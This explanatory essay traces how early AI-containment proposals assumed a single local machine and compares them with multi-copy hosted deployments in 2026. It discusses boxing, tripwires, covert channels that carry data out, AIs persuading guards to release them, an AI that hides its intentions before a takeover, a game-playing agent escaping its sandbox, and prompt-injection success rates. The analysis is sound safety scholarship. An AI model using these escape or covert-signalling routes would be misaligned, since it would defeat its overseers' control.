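# How the picture of AI as a single local machine shaped proposals to contain it

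## What is containment, and where is an AI system when it runs?

In AI safety, containment means limiting what an AI system can reach or affect, whatever the system is trying to do. Some writers call it confinement or capability control. Early proposals for containing advanced AI mostly took for granted five assumptions, which together make up the local picture: the system is one machine in one place, it exists in one copy, its channels to the outside are few and known, one operator runs it, and containment begins before anyone uses it. The leading systems of 2026 instead run as many copies in large data centres, for users who never see the hardware.

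Four measures make up most of the older proposals. Boxing means running an AI on an isolated computer with tightly restricted inputs and outputs. A tripwire is a check that detects a warning sign and stops the system or alerts its operators. An off switch is anything people can use to stop a system from running. A computer with an air gap has no network connection to the outside world.

Containment limits the damage a model can do if its tendencies turn out to be bad, whereas training changes the tendencies themselves. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, makes the same distinction for agents (models connected to software that lets them take actions over many steps) in its engineering report *How we contain Claude across products*. The report counts training, standing instructions and classifiers as ways to shape an agent's tendencies. Its examples of containment include sandboxes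 (restricted computing environments in which a program, or an agent's code, runs) and egress controls (limits on what data may leave a system and where it may go).

Training and containment also fail in different ways. A well-trained model is hard to mislead, but a patient attacker sometimes gets through. In a test of prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in material that the model reads, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 on roughly 0.1% of single attempts. Their success rate rose to 5 or 6% when they could make 100 attempts and adapt. With containment, a password that never enters the sandbox cannot leak out of it, however clever the attack, but the boundary itself may be badly built. Anthropic found that widely used isolation software held up, while a proxy it had written itself failed.

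Another safeguard is to have a human approve each action. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, relied on this at first. Users approved roughly 93% of requests, and the more requests they saw, the less attention they paid to each. Anthropic then added a sandbox where the agent could work mostly without asking for approval, and requests fell by 84%.

### The path of one request

Putting a boundary around an AI system requires knowing where it is. A programmer might ask a hosted model, one that runs on its provider's servers, why a piece of code keeps crashing.

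The application on the programmer's laptop bundles the question with the earlier conversation, some standing instructions and a list of available tools. It sends the bundle over the internet to the provider's API, the interface through which outside users send requests to a model on the provider's servers. Behind the API, a router picks a group of chips that already holds a copy of the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights file and enough hardware can run the model. Engineers use the term "inference" for running a trained model to produce output.

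During inference, the chips first process the whole prompt and then produce the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In large deployments, these two stages may happen on different machines. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the team behind an open-source program for serving models, describes a set-up in which two copies of a model work on the same reply. One copy processes the prompt and sends the intermediate results over a network to the other, which writes the answer.

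Suppose the programmer's question can be answered only by running the code. The model cannot run anything itself, so it produces structured text that names a tool and gives the inputs for it. The agent software receives this text, carries out the action or blocks it, adds the result to the conversation, and sends the whole conversation back through the API as a new request. A long task repeats this loop many times before the final answer appears on the laptop.

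The action can happen in different places, even with one provider and one family of models. When Claude runs code in the claude.ai chat service, the code runs in a container on Anthropic's infrastructure, and the container's files last only for the session. Claude Code runs on the user's machine, with access to the user's files, command line and network. Claude Cowork, a product for general office work, runs code in a virtual machine on the user's desktop, a simulated computer that can access only the folders the user has shared from the real one. Anthropic at first put Cowork's whole agent loop inside the virtual machine, but any failure while the virtual machine was starting made the product unusable, so it later moved the loop out and left only the code execution inside. Other tools, such as remote connectors, run on another company's server, and Anthropic points out that a connector's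 behaviour can change after the user has approved it.

### Where each part sits

In this example, "the AI system" refers to at least five things. They are in different places, and different events end them.

| Part | Where it sits | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Files on the provider's storage, or on the drive of anyone who has downloaded them | Every holder deletes the file |
| Running copy | The memory of a group of chips, usually in a data centre | The server stops, though its operator can load another copy from the file |
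| Conversation | A text record with the user's application or the provider, plus temporary data on the server | Whoever keeps the record deletes it |
| Agent software | The user's machine, a virtual machine on it, or a container on the provider's servers | The user or the provider closes the program |
| Stored memory | Notes, project files and saved state outside the model | Someone deletes or edits the files |

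A conversation is kept outside the model, as text that the application sends with each request. Inference does not change the model's weights. People misplace the conversation more easily than any other part of the system because it seems to happen inside the model. *Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI's model card for a large Chinese model, tells developers to send back everything the model produced earlier, including its reasoning. In the card's example, a user asks for three random numbers, and the model lists five in its reasoning but gives the user only the first three. When the user asks for the other two, the model can recover them only because the application has sent the earlier reasoning back. Any copy of the same model, in any building, could continue that conversation from the text.

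Servers do keep a cache of temporary data for each conversation so that they don't have to process the same text again. According to the vLLM guide, a server can save its state at the end of each prompt, since the next request in a conversation usually begins by repeating that prompt. It can also keep an opening passage that many requests share, such as a standard set of instructions, once that passage has appeared twice. If the server deletes the cache, it has to recompute the data, so the user waits longer but loses none of the conversation.

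Stored memory lasts longer. In Anthropic's account, it includes the notes a product keeps about its user, instruction files in a project folder, shared work folders, and the saved state of agents that run on a schedule. The agent rereads this material each time it starts, so a hostile instruction that gets into it returns in every new session. Replacing the running copy doesn't remove the instruction, which is stored outside that copy.

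### What one copy needs

Outsiders can work out how much hardware a running copy of an open-weight model takes, because the developer publishes the weights for download. Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which has the same number of parameters. Engineers have published detailed hardware figures for K3, and these should also apply to K3.1 Pro.

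K3 stores its weights in a four-bit format, and four bits are half a byte:

2.8 trillion parameters × 0.5 bytes per parameter = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes (TB)

The actual download is a little larger, at about 1.56 TB in 96 files, according to Lambda, a company that rents out AI servers. This is partly because the four-bit format also stores a scaling factor for each block of 32 numbers, which adds about 6%. It is also because some of the model is stored at higher precision. A deployment guide from the chipmaker NVIDIA lists four-bit numbers for the model's "experts", which make up most of it, and 16-bit numbers for other parts. If the whole model used 16-bit numbers, the file would be 5.6 TB.

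All of this has to fit in the memory of the accelerators, the specialised chips that do the arithmetic. An NVIDIA B300 chip has 288 gigabytes of memory, so six could hold the 1.56 TB of weights. In practice one copy takes up a whole eight-chip server, because the caches of all the conversations in progress need memory too. NVIDIA's specification for that server, the DGX B300, lists 2.3 TB of accelerator memory, which leaves roughly 0.7 TB after the weights are loaded. The vLLM team writes that the model "can barely fit". With the older B200 chip, the team says the model needs at least 16 chips, or two servers.

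For any one token, K3 uses only about 104 billion of its parameters, less than 4% of the total, because it selects 16 of its 896 experts. This saves a great deal of computation, but the full set of weights still has to be in memory. The next token may need a different 16 experts, so a smaller machine that loaded only the experts in use would be too slow to be useful.

Lambda tested a copy of K3 on the older chips. It joined two eight-chip servers with a fast network link, put one portion of the model's layers on each server, and split every layer across the eight chips there. Neither server could answer a question without the other. Together they handled 32 requests at once and produced about 298 tokens a second, or roughly nine for each user. One copy of the model therefore ran on two machines, which contradicts the picture of AI as a single local machine in a way its critics do not usually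 mention.

The hardware is also bulky, although the weights fit on a portable drive. A DGX B300 with its own power supplies weighs 168 kg, stands 44 cm high and 90 cm deep, and uses 14.5 kilowatts, far more than a household socket can deliver.

However, a frontier model does not strictly need a data centre. NVIDIA's *When One GPU Isn't Enough* (2026) describes running GLM-5.3, another very large model, across two linked desk-side workstations because it is too big for one. A frontier model does not strictly need NVIDIA chips either. The vLLM guide lists eight AMD chips as an alternative for K3, and TechNode reports that Huawei has announced support for K3.1 Pro on its own processors. Still, few companies make chips with enough memory, and a copy of a model this size needs at least eight of them.

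### Many copies at several sites

If one copy serves a few dozen requests at a time, a provider with millions of users needs many copies. NVIDIA's deployment guide for K3 includes a layout with two eight-chip copies behind a single router, which assigns each request based partly on the data each copy has cached. Adding another copy is routine. Under vLLM's deployment instructions, *Kimi K3*, an engineer runs the same start command on another server, and the router registers the new copy automatically. The user still sees one address and one model name.

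The data centers that house these copies have become very large. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks sites by IT power, the electrical capacity available to the computing hardware. In November 2026 the research group ranked the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle first, at about 1,037 megawatts, ahead of Colossus 2 at about 946 and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene at about 824. By comparison, San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI expects about four in five of its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The largest site under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

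If Colossus 2 consisted entirely of DGX B300 servers, each running one copy of K3, its 946 megawatts could power roughly 65,000 copies. A real site would run fewer, because networking equipment takes some of the power and the same building may be training new models or serving several customers. But even a tenth of 65,000 would be thousands of copies in one place.

"One place" can mean several buildings. Epoch AI counts a group of buildings as one data centre if they are near each other, usually less than 10 km apart, and share a hardware owner or a facility operator, whether or not a network links them. A provider can also use several sites without owning them. Epoch AI's records list Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, which SpaceXAI owns, and of the New Carlisle site, which bears Amazon's name. The company responsible for the model is then different from the company that owns the machines,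 so the assumption of one operator fails even before any customer connects.

A hosted model is far more scattered than a single local machine. The programmer's conversation may be on a laptop in one country and the copy that answers it in another, while the tool that acts on the answer belongs to a third company. Containing any one of these would not contain the others. The running copies, however, depend on heavy equipment, a large supply of electricity and enough cooling to match. Epoch AI can estimate the size of the big sites from satellite images, building permits and visible cooling equipment, which nobody could do for a program that ran on ordinary office computers.

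That visibility depends on scale, though. Epoch AI says that sites below 100 megawatts are harder to find. A single DGX B300, enough to run one copy of K3, draws about one seven-thousandth of that power. A provider could hardly hide tens of thousands of copies, but someone could run two or three in a server room that looks like any other.

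## What kind of machine did the early proposals picture?

Between 1951 and 2016, most people who wrote about controlling advanced AI said little about hardware. The remedies they discussed are the main evidence of what kind of machine they pictured. Cutting the power, for example, stops a machine only if it depends on one supply and someone in charge can reach the switch.

### A switch, an instructor and a locked house

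Alan Turing mentioned an off switch in a BBC radio talk in May 1951, "Can Digital Computers Think?". He said that machines might come to think better than people, and that people would then feel humbled even if they could keep the machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments". He made the remark in passing and did not recommend the switch as a safeguard. A switch suited the computers of the time, which filled a room and had operators beside them. But Turing spoke of machines in the plural. In another talk from about the same year, he imagined machines that would never die, would sharpen their wits by conversing with each other, and would at some stage take control. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments, lists that talk as a description of a rapid move from machine intelligence to machine takeover. Turing's switch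 requires the machines to be in a known place with someone in charge of the power, but there can be more than one of them.

The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker, described the machine in much more detail in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He expected the first such machine to contain a vast artificial neural network whose parts worked in parallel. Tiny radio transmitters might connect the parts over distances much shorter than the machine itself. The machine would also directly control a large ordinary computer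 and an expensive information-retrieval system, and an instructor would teach it by reward and punishment, as one teaches a child.

Good thought of one machine partly because a spare would be too expensive to build. He estimated that simulating all the neurons of a brain might cost $100 billion, at $10 a neuron. He doubted that funders would provide more than a "millikeynes", about £100 million, which was a thousandth of the value an economist had put on the life of John Maynard Keynes.

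Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The method of control would therefore come from the machine after people had built it and begun to use it, and Good proposed no box or guard. He assumed that the machine would be in one place, with one copy (at least at first) and one operator, but not that it would communicate only through narrow channels or be contained before use. His machine, with its neural network, parallel hardware, training by reward and enormous budget, is closer to the systems of 2026 than the sealed computers in some later proposals are.

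By the 1990s confinement was a definite proposal, which Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, credited to Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology. Drexler had argued that people could surround superhuman devices with rules or physical barriers, then examine their results and use them safely. Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, called confinement "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house, with limited data access to masters who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner would do a year of thinking in about 32 seconds of the masters' time. Within a few such years, Vinge argued, the prisoner could surely come up with helpful advice that would incidentally set them free.

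In Vinge's analogy, the house is one place, its data link is a narrow, known channel, and the masters are a single operator. Vinge adopted these assumptions to argue against Drexler's idea and did not hold them himself. His own list of routes to superhuman intelligence included a large computer network that might "wake up" together with its users, and nobody could confine such a network to one place.

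Vinge objected to rules for a different reason. He wrote that rules strict enough to be safe would produce a device less able than an unrestricted one, so human competition would favour the more dangerous version. The same reasoning applies to confinement, and it recurs in the later dispute over whether owners would keep an AI confined.

### The sealed computer

Yudkowsky (2002) gave the most complete statement of the local picture while arguing against it. His mailing-list post, *AI-Box Experiments*, includes a short dialogue in which "Person1" asks why people can't keep an AI in sealed hardware, with one communications channel to the original programmers, until the programmers are convinced that it is safe. That question contains all five assumptions: the sealed hardware is one place, the AI is a single thing that is either in or out, one channel connects it to the world, the programmers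 run it, and nobody else uses it until they have approved it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked on AI safety at what was then the Singularity Institute, told "Person2" that however good the box was, an AI that thinks faster and better than a person would simply persuade the programmers to let it out. His reason was that "Humans are not secure", and he offered to test this by role-play. He questioned only whether the guards could resist persuasion, so a reader could accept his argument and still imagine the AI as a sealed computer in a room.

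In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers suggested using software to contain early AI systems. Their creators would build them in virtual worlds, simulated environments that run inside a computer, where the systems could act freely without acting directly on people. The creators would watch how the systems behaved and then decide whether to give them more access. In the ideal case, which Chalmers called a "leakproof singularity", nothing would get out of the simulation.

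Chalmers then argued that this ideal was impossible, or at least pointless. An AI is no use to people unless they can observe it, and observing it lets information out. Its creators would presumably also be able to connect it to the internet or to physical equipment, and many of its benefits would depend on that connection. A system far above human level could persuade them to connect it, for example by describing the diseases it could cure. Chalmers thought that even without talking to people, a system with access to human texts could model human psychology and behave in ways that led observers to release it. He therefore advised creators to limit what goes in as well as what comes out, by avoiding direct communication and giving the system as little information about humans as possible.

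Chalmers still considered virtual worlds worthwhile for the early stages, when systems are near or somewhat above human level. Creators could first watch, then allow limited communication, and only then connect a system to the physical world and let it work on its own code. If they distrusted the systems in one simulation, they could slow it down and carry on with others. He was reluctant to have them switch it off, since that might amount to genocide if the systems were conscious.

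His plan allows for many systems and many virtual worlds, so it does not rely on there being only one copy. It relies heavily on known channels and on containment before use. The developers of today's language models break his rule about input at the first step, because they train the models on huge amounts of human writing. Before anyone uses it, a model already holds a great deal of information about the people who would guard it.

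### Oracles and test containers

In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at the University of Oxford, examined an "oracle", an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. The machine is isolated, and the people who question it also guard it. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. Alignment Forum's *AI Boxing (Containment)*, an overview of containment measures, likewise warns that even letting people read an AI's text carries some risk.

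The AI in Person1's question waits in its box until the programmers approve it, whereas an oracle does its useful work inside the box and may never leave. The oracle is the early design most like a chatbot, which also mostly answers questions. But the guards in the 2012 design are a small, careful group, while a public chatbot takes questions from millions of strangers.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought these ideas to a much wider public. He treated boxing and tripwires as forms of "capability control" that the project building the AI would apply, and he regarded such control as a temporary and auxiliary measure at best. In his main story of a takeover, an AI hides its intentions while it is weak. If it is on an isolated computer, it persuades its guards to connect it or hacks its way out, and may then spread over the internet to gain more hardware. Bostrom also counted the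 ease of copying software among the advantages that digital minds would have over biological ones.

Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, came closest to describing a real research laboratory. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.) They expected the first AGI to appear in an experiment, probably with bugs. Their "container" is added to the software on which the AGI runs so that developers can test the system safely and trust what they observe. They discussed limiting the connections to an AGI's data centre, which is larger than a box in a room. They also wanted to prevent separate experiments on the same hardware from communicating, which would be unnecessary if there were only one system.

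Their main example is a system trained to get the highest possible score in Super Mario Brothers. It finds bugs in the game and uses them to reach the simulated console underneath, then the computer running the simulation. Its score rises sharply with each escape. It is now running code on a server, where it might find the internet and all the other copies of Mario with low scores. They also expected many kinds of AGI to have an incentive to copy themselves onto other computers.

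Babcock and colleagues proposed the container for testing an AGI before use, not for running a public product. They noted two difficulties with this approach. The tests that would show whether an AGI is safe to test may themselves be unsafe. The first AGI may also emerge unexpectedly from a design meant for narrower tasks, in which case the experiment might run without suitable safeguards because nobody thought it needed them.

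### Which proposal relied on which assumption

In the table, "yes" means that the remedy, or the argument against it, depends on the assumption.

| Text | One place | One copy | Few and known channels | One operator | Containment before use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing (1951) | Yes | No | Not discussed | Yes | No |
| Good (1965) | Yes | Yes, at first | No | Yes | No |
| Vinge (1993), the locked house | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, people use it while it is confined |
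| Yudkowsky (2002), Person1's question | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chalmers (2010) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes | No, people use it while it is confined |
| Bostrom (2014) | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Babcock and colleagues (2016) | Yes, up to a data centre | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only Person1 needs all five. Several authors readily dropped the assumption of a single copy, and some expected copies to spread across networks as soon as containment failed. They used the local picture only for the period before an escape, when people could still intervene.

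In every row, one person or group is in charge of the machine, although Bostrom and others worried about rival projects. This is the most widely shared assumption in these texts, and it is among the first to fail for a hosted model, which may run on another company's computers.

Companies now normally sell a model by running many copies of it on networked computers, and some copies have internet access. These authors would have counted some of this as an escape. However, the provider still controls the machines that run the hosted copies. Bostrom, and Babcock and colleagues, imagined an escaped copy running somewhere its developers had not chosen and might not be able to find.

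### Could one small project pull ahead?

The picture of AI as a single local machine would matter less if powerful AI were bound to emerge gradually from many companies at once. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about this in late 2008 on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Their exchange became known as the "foom" debate, after Yudkowsky's word for a sudden leap in ability.

Yudkowsky thought that a single project could go from modest ability to overwhelming superiority within weeks or even hours. He pointed out that human brains are built much like chimpanzee brains, yet only humans went to the Moon, so a limited change in design can have a huge effect. An AI that can improve its own design also uses each improvement to make more. He compared this to the first nuclear reactor. The reaction dies away as long as each splitting atom causes fewer than one further split on average, and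 it grows by itself once the average passes one. The builders may notice little change as they approach that threshold.

Chalmers later gave a simple way to see what this argument depends on. Suppose each generation of AI builds a successor that is 10% more capable by some measure. After 50 generations, the latest system is about 117 times as capable as the first:

1.10⁵⁰ ≈ 117

If the gains shrink by half each time, to 5%, then 2.5% and so on, the total improvement never gets much beyond 21%, however many generations follow:

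1.10 × 1.05 × 1.025 × … ≈ 1.21

Chalmers called diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an intelligence explosion. But he found steady or rising returns plausible, because small differences in ability, such as the one between Turing and an average person, seem to lead to large differences in what people can design.

Steady returns would produce an intelligence explosion but would not determine where it happens, which was Hanson's main objection. He argued that economic innovation consists mostly of many small improvements, and that any one firm gets most of them from others. Farming and industry both sped up growth enormously, yet no single farm or factory outgrew the rest of the world. To test the idea, he described an imaginary company called UberTool, which owns tools for improving its own tools and keeps them secret. He thought investors would be right to doubt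 that UberTool could soon take over the world economy, because most of what it needs would still come from outside. Likewise, he thought an AI project that shared and traded its results should outperform one that worked in isolation. Hanson also expected the first human-level AI to come from copying human brains into software, which would lead to vast numbers of copies and many competing owners.

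Yudkowsky answered that AI projects might have little to trade. If two systems represent knowledge differently, one can't simply take over a skill the other has learned. A project with the right design would then gain more from working on its own system than from anything its rivals could sell it.

The AI industry of 2026 fits Hanson's view of scale. The leading systems come from large companies that have enormous data centres and depend on outside chipmakers, software and research. Moonshot AI publishes the weights of some of its most capable models, an extreme form of the sharing Hanson had in mind. Yudkowsky's expectation of generality has held up better. One trained network now writes code, answers medical questions and plans a journey, and its developers did not have to buy or build a separate module for each skill.

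"Local" can also mean either confined to one project or confined to one place. Yudkowsky's argument needed a single project to pull ahead, but that project could be a company running thousands of copies of its AI at several sites. His side would gain support if one company's AI sped up its research so much that rivals fell further behind, even though they read the same papers and bought the same chips. Short leads, with new methods spreading within months, would favour Hanson. Neither outcome would show that the AI was a single machine that a guard could stand beside.

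### Services instead of a single mind

Drexler, whose idea of confinement Vinge had attacked, pictured AI differently in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that AI was developing as a collection of services, each doing a limited task, such as translating a document or designing a chip. Because some services help to build others, AI research could speed itself up, and the collection as a whole could come to surpass people at almost everything without any one system that had long-term goals and rewrote itself. People could still build such a system, but they would not need it to get the benefits.

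On this view, there is no single system to contain, and no initial assumption of one copy or one operator. Someone who wants to contain a translation service can limit the documents it receives and where its output goes, but those limits don't constrain the chip-design service. The risk then lies more in how people combine the services and what they use them for.

Hosted models fit part of this description. A customer buys answers through an API, a standard request has a beginning and an end, and the developer can choose to keep no memory between requests. But Drexler's services were mostly specialised, while the same general model is now used in many products. Agents also work on long tasks and can carry notes between sessions. Drexler's account will look stronger if customers increasingly buy narrow tools and those tools perform best, and weaker if customers prefer one general agent with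 broad access and a long memory.

### Would the owners keep the box shut?

Kaj Sotala, a researcher on AI risk, pointed out in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2018) that an AI's owners might release it deliberately. This is a simpler problem than whether the AI could get out, which is the focus of most discussions of boxing. The owners might come to trust the AI or believe that it deserves freedom. The most ordinary motive is gain, because a system that can access current data and act without waiting for a person is worth more than one that can only send messages from a sealed room. If one firm profits by giving its AI more freedom, its competitors feel pressure to do the same.

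Sotala's argument doesn't depend on the AI being a brilliant manipulator or the containment having a flaw, and much of its basis was already in the earlier texts. Vinge had expected competition to favour less restricted machines, and Chalmers had argued that containing AI would mean giving up many of its benefits. Babcock and colleagues began by complaining that existing proposals seemed too burdensome for competitive projects to adopt. They suggested looking for less burdensome measures, and doubted that AI researchers of 2016 would adopt anything that took much more effort than installing a software library.

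Companies have since connected their models to the internet, customers' files and other firms' tools without any AI having to persuade them. They did so mostly because customers want these connections. Anthropic's decision to move Claude Cowork's agent loop out of its virtual machine is a small example of the same pressure from customers.

Commercial incentives do not always work against containment, though. Anthropic's sandbox for Claude Code made the product more convenient because users had fewer requests to approve. Sotala's argument applies mainly to barriers that make a system less useful. A counterexample would be a company that kept up an expensive barrier for years while less cautious competitors took its customers.

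### Back to the basement

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that something like the local picture remains likely, despite the growth of data centres. He recalls a scenario that people commonly discussed a decade or two earlier, in which a small team builds a "brain in a box in a basement", a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months, using very little computing power. He does not expect today's language models to bring this about.

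Byrnes's argument starts from the human brain, which runs on roughly 20 watts. The server that runs one copy of Kimi K3 draws about 700 times as much. People learn new subjects, invent tools and build companies without first reading billions of pages. Byrnes infers that there is a fairly simple and very powerful way of learning that AI researchers have not yet found. An AI built on it would need far less computing power than a large language model.

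Byrnes also expects the change to be abrupt. Language models became useful early because they learn from human writing and can imitate it while they are still quite limited. A system that had to work things out for itself would look useless for longer. He argues that by the time it could compete with a language model at all, it would need little further research to become superintelligent. Regulators who watched for large data centres or impressive products might see nothing until very late.

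One objection is that language models may become superintelligent first. Another is that they may discover the new method themselves, in which case it would appear inside a large company already running thousands of AI agents, not in someone's basement. The brain is also weaker evidence than it seems. It proves that efficient general intelligence is possible, but evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce it, and nobody knows how much research people would need to match it.

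Most of the available evidence, including today's data centres, can't refute Byrnes's claim, because it concerns a method that nobody has yet found. This also makes the claim hard to test in time. The most useful early sign that he is right would be a small system that learns several unrelated skills from little data, without imitating people, and improves quickly when its builders make modest changes. His view becomes less likely if researchers keep looking for such a method and every gain in general ability still takes more hardware and more human-written data.

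If Byrnes is right, three of the five assumptions would hold again, since there would be one machine in one place with one small team in charge of it. The other two would not hold automatically, because an ordinary research computer is connected to the internet, and a team that thinks its experiment is unimpressive has little reason to disconnect it or to finish safety tests before using it. Babcock and colleagues had warned in 2016 that a team could be surprised in this way.

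The escape of a superintelligent program that fitted on a basement machine would also be harder to reverse, because the program could run on a very large number of the world's computers. Only some of them could run a stolen or escaped copy of Kimi K3.

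## What did an AI box have to do?

The sealed computer in Yudkowsky's dialogue had a single channel to its programmers. People who worked on shared computers in the early 1970s already knew that a program can send messages through means not designed for communication. Later writers on AI boxing borrowed many of their ideas.

### The confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer could run someone else's program on confidential data without the data reaching the program's owner. If the program gives wrong answers, the customer has evidence and can demand compensation, but the customer usually doesn't find out about a leak.

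The program can simply store the data until its owner next calls it, or write the data to a file that the owner can read. The owner also has a legitimate need for a copy of the customer's bill, so the program can encode data in the amount charged. It can even leak data without sending a message, by alternating between heavy calculation and heavy use of the disk. Another program on the same machine can detect the pattern from changes in the machine's performance. Lampson, a computer scientist at Xerox, called this a covert channel, meaning one that nobody intended for carrying information. Such a channel may be very slow, but with a suitable code it will carry data reliably as long as the program has any effect on the machine's performance.

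To prevent leaks, Lampson first required that a confined program keep no memory from one call to the next. If it also never called another program, nothing could leak, but this is impractical because programs constantly need the operating system. He therefore allowed calls to programs that the customer trusts, and required any other program in the chain to be confined too. The customer should decide what goes into the channels that remain. For example, the customer could work out the bill, and the program's owner could accept or refuse it. The operating system could disguise the pattern of disk use by slowing the program down or adding pointless disk requests. Where that was too inefficient, the customer could limit how much data a covert channel carries and accept some leakage. Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

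His computer was in one place but otherwise did not fit the local picture. Several people's programs ran on it at once, and the customer did not trust the program's owner. The covert channels existed because programs shared hardware. In these respects, the original confinement problem is closer to that of a rented server in a data centre than to that of a sealed machine with one AI on it.

### Questions and answers

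Lampson wanted to keep data in. An AI box also has to limit the AI's influence, which is harder because an AI affects the world whenever someone acts on its output.

In *Leakproofing the Singularity*, Yampolskiy (2012) applied the confinement problem to AI and tried to address the difficulties Chalmers had raised about a leakproof simulation. He proposed asking the AI only "safe questions". People must be able to answer a safe question without the AI, though more slowly, and each possible answer must be equally likely to be right. He imagined a scientist with two possible cures for cancer, each needing about three years to develop and test. If the scientist starts with the wrong one, the cure arrives three years late. The AI can suggest which to try first, and its reply is a single bit, equivalent to one yes or no. A group of experts would review each question beforehand. Yampolskiy hoped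 this protocol would delay the dangers of superintelligence while people got some benefit from it.

The oracle that Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom examined in the same year could give fuller answers. Open-ended answers make an oracle much more useful, but they also give it more ways to influence the reader. A page of 2,000 characters, at eight bits each, holds 16,000 bits, which is enough for a persuasive argument or a design with a flaw the reader can't see. Periodic resets of the AI's memory, which Alignment Forum lists among the usual boxing strategies, would apply Lampson's rule against memory to such a system.

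### What twenty answers can carry

A limit on the number of answers puts an exact limit on the information that gets out. Each yes or no doubles the number of possible replies, so the number of different replies that 20 answers can make is:

2²⁰ = 1,048,576

Twenty bits hold two and a half characters of text, so an AI could hardly use them to argue with a guard. But it could use them to pick out any one of 1,048,576 messages if the receiver already had the list. For example, an accomplice might have a numbered set of instructions and need only the number.

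The two sides may not even need to agree on a list. Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, argues that general knowledge can take its place. An ordinary leaky program has no reason to choose the most damaging part of a customer's record. Two AI agents that reason about each other might both recognise that the most damaging part is whether the customer has a certain disease, which a single bit could then reveal. A narrow channel would still limit the harm if the damage depended on many details, or if the agents had no common basis for choosing what to send. Schroeder de Witt reports no experiment of his own, but he cites findings that language models often settle on the same conventions without discussing them.

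Twenty answers can also mislead a reader who has no accomplice. Suppose each answer settles one choice in the design of a machine. If the experts find both answers to every question acceptable, they have approved 1,048,576 different machines, more than they can examine. Yampolskiy's rule works best when the questions are unrelated.

Someone also has to count the answers. If a million customers each receive one yes or no from the same system, it has sent out a million bits, or 125 kilobytes, enough for about 20,000 words.

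### Six requirements for a container

Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) developed their 2016 container proposal further in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, which divides the problem into seven parts. One part, predicting what an AGI might want and be able to do, is preparation. The other six amount to requirements for the container.

Babcock and colleagues also sorted containment measures into three levels by cost. Light containment, such as a firewall or an ordinary sandbox, is convenient enough for researchers to use even if they don't expect to build anything dangerous. Medium containment, such as specialised hardware, makes the work more expensive but keeps the cost within the same order of magnitude. Heavy containment, such as putting the data centre somewhere very inaccessible, has to be strong enough that there are good theoretical reasons to trust it against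 a superintelligence. They expected any team that used heavy containment in a competitive race to fall behind.

Researchers have to be willing to keep using the container. If it doesn't work with their tools, someone will eventually break an essential part of it to get on with an experiment. Light measures take a little time to set up. Medium ones may also force researchers to give up the software they work with best, and heavy ones may cause the project to lose its lead over competitors.

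The container has to isolate the AI by restricting where its code runs and what it can change. Virtual machines and operating-system restrictions provide light isolation with little overhead, but Babcock and colleagues found that every major product of this kind they examined had had a critical flaw within the previous two years. For medium isolation, software can imitate the processor one instruction at a time, which makes everything run much more slowly. Physical disconnection would not be enough by itself, because the AI could still tamper with the tests, the monitoring or the hardware.

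They expected an AGI to need many linked computers in one data centre. Each would run a trusted program alongside the AI's process to enforce the rules, but existing tools were not designed for this. They were also unsure how to handle graphics chips, which do much of the computing for AI, because the software that drives them is complicated and needs deep access to the machine.

**Control of information.** An AI could use facts about its guards, books on negotiation or manuals for its own computer to plan an escape. Light containment leaves such material out, perhaps with a content filter, but may miss some of it in a large dataset. Medium containment limits the AI to a virtual environment with few clues about the real world, so there are many real problems it can't work on. Heavy containment would need a proof that the environment reveals nothing important, and such a proof may be impossible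 to find. Any limit on information also makes it harder to teach an AI what people value, because the AI could use that knowledge to manipulate them.

**Reliable staff.** Babcock and colleagues expected very few people to deal with the AI directly, so the project could screen and train them carefully. They would have to resist the AI's arguments and avoid unsafe actions that look harmless, such as plugging something in. An employee might also release the AI for ideological reasons. The lightest measure is to warn staff. At the medium level, a second group would supervise the work live and practise with drills, and the AI would be prevented from building up knowledge of the researchers across runs. The heaviest measure is to allow only a few yes-or-no answers, which removes most of the risk of persuasion and most of the AI's usefulness.

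The container needs tripwires that the AI can neither study nor disable. Their main drawback is false alarms, which may lead developers to turn them off.

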